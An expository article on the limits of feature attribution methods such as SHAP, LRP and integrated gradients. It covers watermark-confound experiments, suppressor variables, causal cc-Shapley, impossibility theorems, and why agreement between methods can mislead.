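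The experiment used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had one, and in the third version, no photographs did. For each version, convolutional networks were trained on five random splits of the data, with five sets of starting weights per split.

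The networks did learn different things. Those trained on confounded data had an AUC of 0.92 on similarly confounded test images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then explained the same test images with and without the watermark. Their score divides the average absolute attribution of a watermark pixel by that of a pixel anywhere in the image, so 1 means no special emphasis. The first three rows of the table give the mean score for cat pictures with the watermark, and the last two cover cats and dogs together:

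| | Gradient SHAP | LRP-epsilon | LRP-alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded training data | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced training data | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermarks in training | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Variance explained by the watermark's presence in the test image | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| Variance explained by confounded or balanced training | 2% | 3% | 3% |

All three methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark. Clark and colleagues also scored two kinds of image that don't depend on any network. An edge-detection filter scored 1.79 on the same cat pictures, about the same as SHAP and LRP, and the pictures' brightness values scored 1.40.

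A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. Networks trained with darker animals and lighter vehicles relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer separated the classes. Yet Gradient SHAP and both LRP rules assigned more attribution to the lightness channel in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

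Clark and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that visually salient structures drive attributions largely independently of the model. Adding a watermark changes the input, so a method that correctly reports the effect of each pixel may well respond to it. The networks trained without watermarks did react to them, with AUC falling from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. The score also ignores the sign of each attribution, so it can't distinguish a shortcut, which should push the output towards "dog", from mere subtraction of the watermark, which need not favour either class.

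The low figures in the table's last row are harder to dismiss. An analyst who sees a highlighted watermark can't tell from the size of its attributions whether the network uses it as a shortcut, and a second heatmap from the other method doesn't help. A much better test would be to add the watermark to pictures of cats and check whether the network classifies them as dogs.

### The reply that attributions describe the model

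Defenders of SHAP and LRP can answer that attributions are supposed to describe the model, and that the model $x_1 - x_2$ really does use $x_2$. This is a good reply to the charge that the methods make an error. It also limits what anyone may conclude from them. For this model:

| Conclusion from the large attribution for $x_2$ | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The output changes if the recorded $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ doesn't | Yes |
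| Predictions will get worse if the second sensor fails | Yes |
| $x_2$ predicts the target by itself | No |
| More noise in the world changes the output | No, because $x_1$ rises with $x_2$ |
| Acting on whatever causes the noise changes the target | No |

The first two conclusions matter to an engineer who has to keep the system running. Haufe and colleagues argue that explaining only the model's function is not enough to diagnose models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. This seems right for discoveries and interventions, which concern the world outside the model. It is too broad for diagnosis, because an engineer needs to anticipate faults like a failed noise sensor. But their warning applies to one common diagnosis, checking whether a model is unfair. A large attribution for sex or race may mean that the model discriminates, or that it uses sex or race to remove an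 irrelevant difference between groups from another feature.

Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should call a feature important only if the feature has a statistical association with the target. Testing each feature separately for such an association would catch $x_2$, but it would also reject some useful features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this point with a target that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither predicts the target by itself, but together they determine it. (The paper uses 0 and 1 instead, for which each feature does have an association with the target.)

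Martin and Haufe's own solution relies on causal knowledge. In their main example, a blood glucose reading depends on whether the patient has diabetes and on how much carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes, $C$ is carbohydrate intake at breakfast, with a mean of 60, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is not associated with diabetes. But among patients with a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99.9% for an intake of 10, 21% for an intake of 60 and less than 0.01% for an intake of 110. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes unlikely. Shapley values that condition on the observed glucose therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against the disease.

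The cc-Shapley method calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly. Breakfast would then carry no information about diabetes, so its attribution is zero. This answers the medical question, but the analyst has to know which variables cause which. The attribution also no longer describes the predictor, which needs breakfast as an input.

### What a SHAP value leaves open about the model

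Even readings that concern only the model can be wrong. People often take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value of zero to mean that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is generally valid.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves theorems about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

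The proof assumes that some of the background data lies outside the interval the user is asking about around the feature's current value. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that interval with arbitrary linear pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

Two small networks with one input show why the theorem holds. The input is 1 and the SHAP reference is 3:

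| Network | Output at 1 | Output at 3 | Slope at 1 | SHAP | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both SHAP values are 1, although a small increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second. With one feature, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the difference between the outputs at 1 and 3, whatever the network does near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both that behaviour and that attribution.

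It follows that no rule can reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest over all models with the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. The result describes the worst case, and trained networks may fail less than the counterexamples. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in a simple average case. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, at $x = 1$ and with a suitable background, the attribution and the slope differ in sign at least 28% of the time.

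They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

However, this experiment exaggerates the problem that the theorem describes, because the direction was predicted from the attribution, which fails even for a linear model. If a feature has a positive weight, its SHAP value is negative for every input below the feature's mean, so the sign is wrong about half the time. In a linear model, dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean would recover the right direction. No such correction exists for the two networks above, because the user sees the same information for both.

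### Whether the theorems apply to LRP

LRP doesn't meet the definition of completeness, since its relevances add up to the output (if conservation holds) rather than to the output minus a background average. This difference matters in the two networks. LRP-0 with the biases in the denominators equals the gradient times the input, so it gives 1 and −1, which match the direction of each slope.

The theorem does not apply to LRP-0 on ReLU networks without biases. With a reference of zero, where such a network outputs zero, the relevances do add up to the required difference. But doubling all the inputs doubles the output, so the network's behaviour near an input restricts its behaviour further away, and this class of models is not rich enough for the theorem.

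Other LRP rules don't fit the framework. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that an attribution depends only on the function, the background and the input, but LRP-gamma and the alpha-beta rule can produce different relevances for two networks that compute the same function.

LRP isn't reliable for the same questions just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. LRP-0 can show whether a very small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output, if the user accounts for the input's sign, but a feature with zero relevance may still have a large effect when the change is slightly bigger. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the alpha-beta rule gives no negative relevance for a positive logit, so it can't show direction. For the second network in the table, this rule would give a relevance of 0 or 1, depending on how it treats the bias.

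Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

### Agreement between methods with shared assumptions

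Agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients should not make a user more confident about the direction of an effect. In each counterexample in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same attribution. A user could add five more such methods, see perfect agreement and still know nothing about the slope.

A second method adds less evidence the more likely it is to repeat the first method's mistakes. Suppose half of all features are informative, meaning they carry information about the target, and a method highlights 90% of these and 30% of the rest. A highlighted feature then has a 75% chance of being informative. If a second method has the same rates and makes its errors independently, the chance rises to 90% for a feature that both highlight. If the second method always highlights the same features as the first, the chance stays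 at 75%. The problem is worse for $x_1 - x_2$, because SHAP and LRP-0 both highlight the suppressor every time.

On the cat and dog pictures, both methods used zero as their reference. Clark and colleagues chose an all-zero reference for Gradient SHAP, and LRP has zero built in. In the original coding, zero stood for black, so the bright watermark had large values, and both Gradient SHAP and LRP-epsilon gave the watermarked area more emphasis when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding, so that zero stood for white, and trained new networks, which classified the pictures about as well as before. Both methods now gave the watermarked area less emphasis when the watermark was present.

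The alpha-beta rule still emphasized the watermark, so its disagreement with LRP-epsilon revealed what the agreement between SHAP and LRP-epsilon had hidden. Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients also don't provide independent evidence here, because they are nearly the same calculation when both use an all-zero reference. Their scores for watermarked cats in the confounded setting were 1.87 and 1.89.

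A fair comparison of SHAP and LRP requires matching their references, but this makes their agreement less informative about anything that depends on the reference. An analyst can check for this by changing both references together, for example from black to the average image, and seeing whether the result they agreed on changes. For images, it also helps to compare each heatmap with the output of an edge filter. If the SHAP heatmap resembles the filter's output as closely as it resembles the LRP heatmap, the two methods may agree because of the image itself rather than anything the network has learned.
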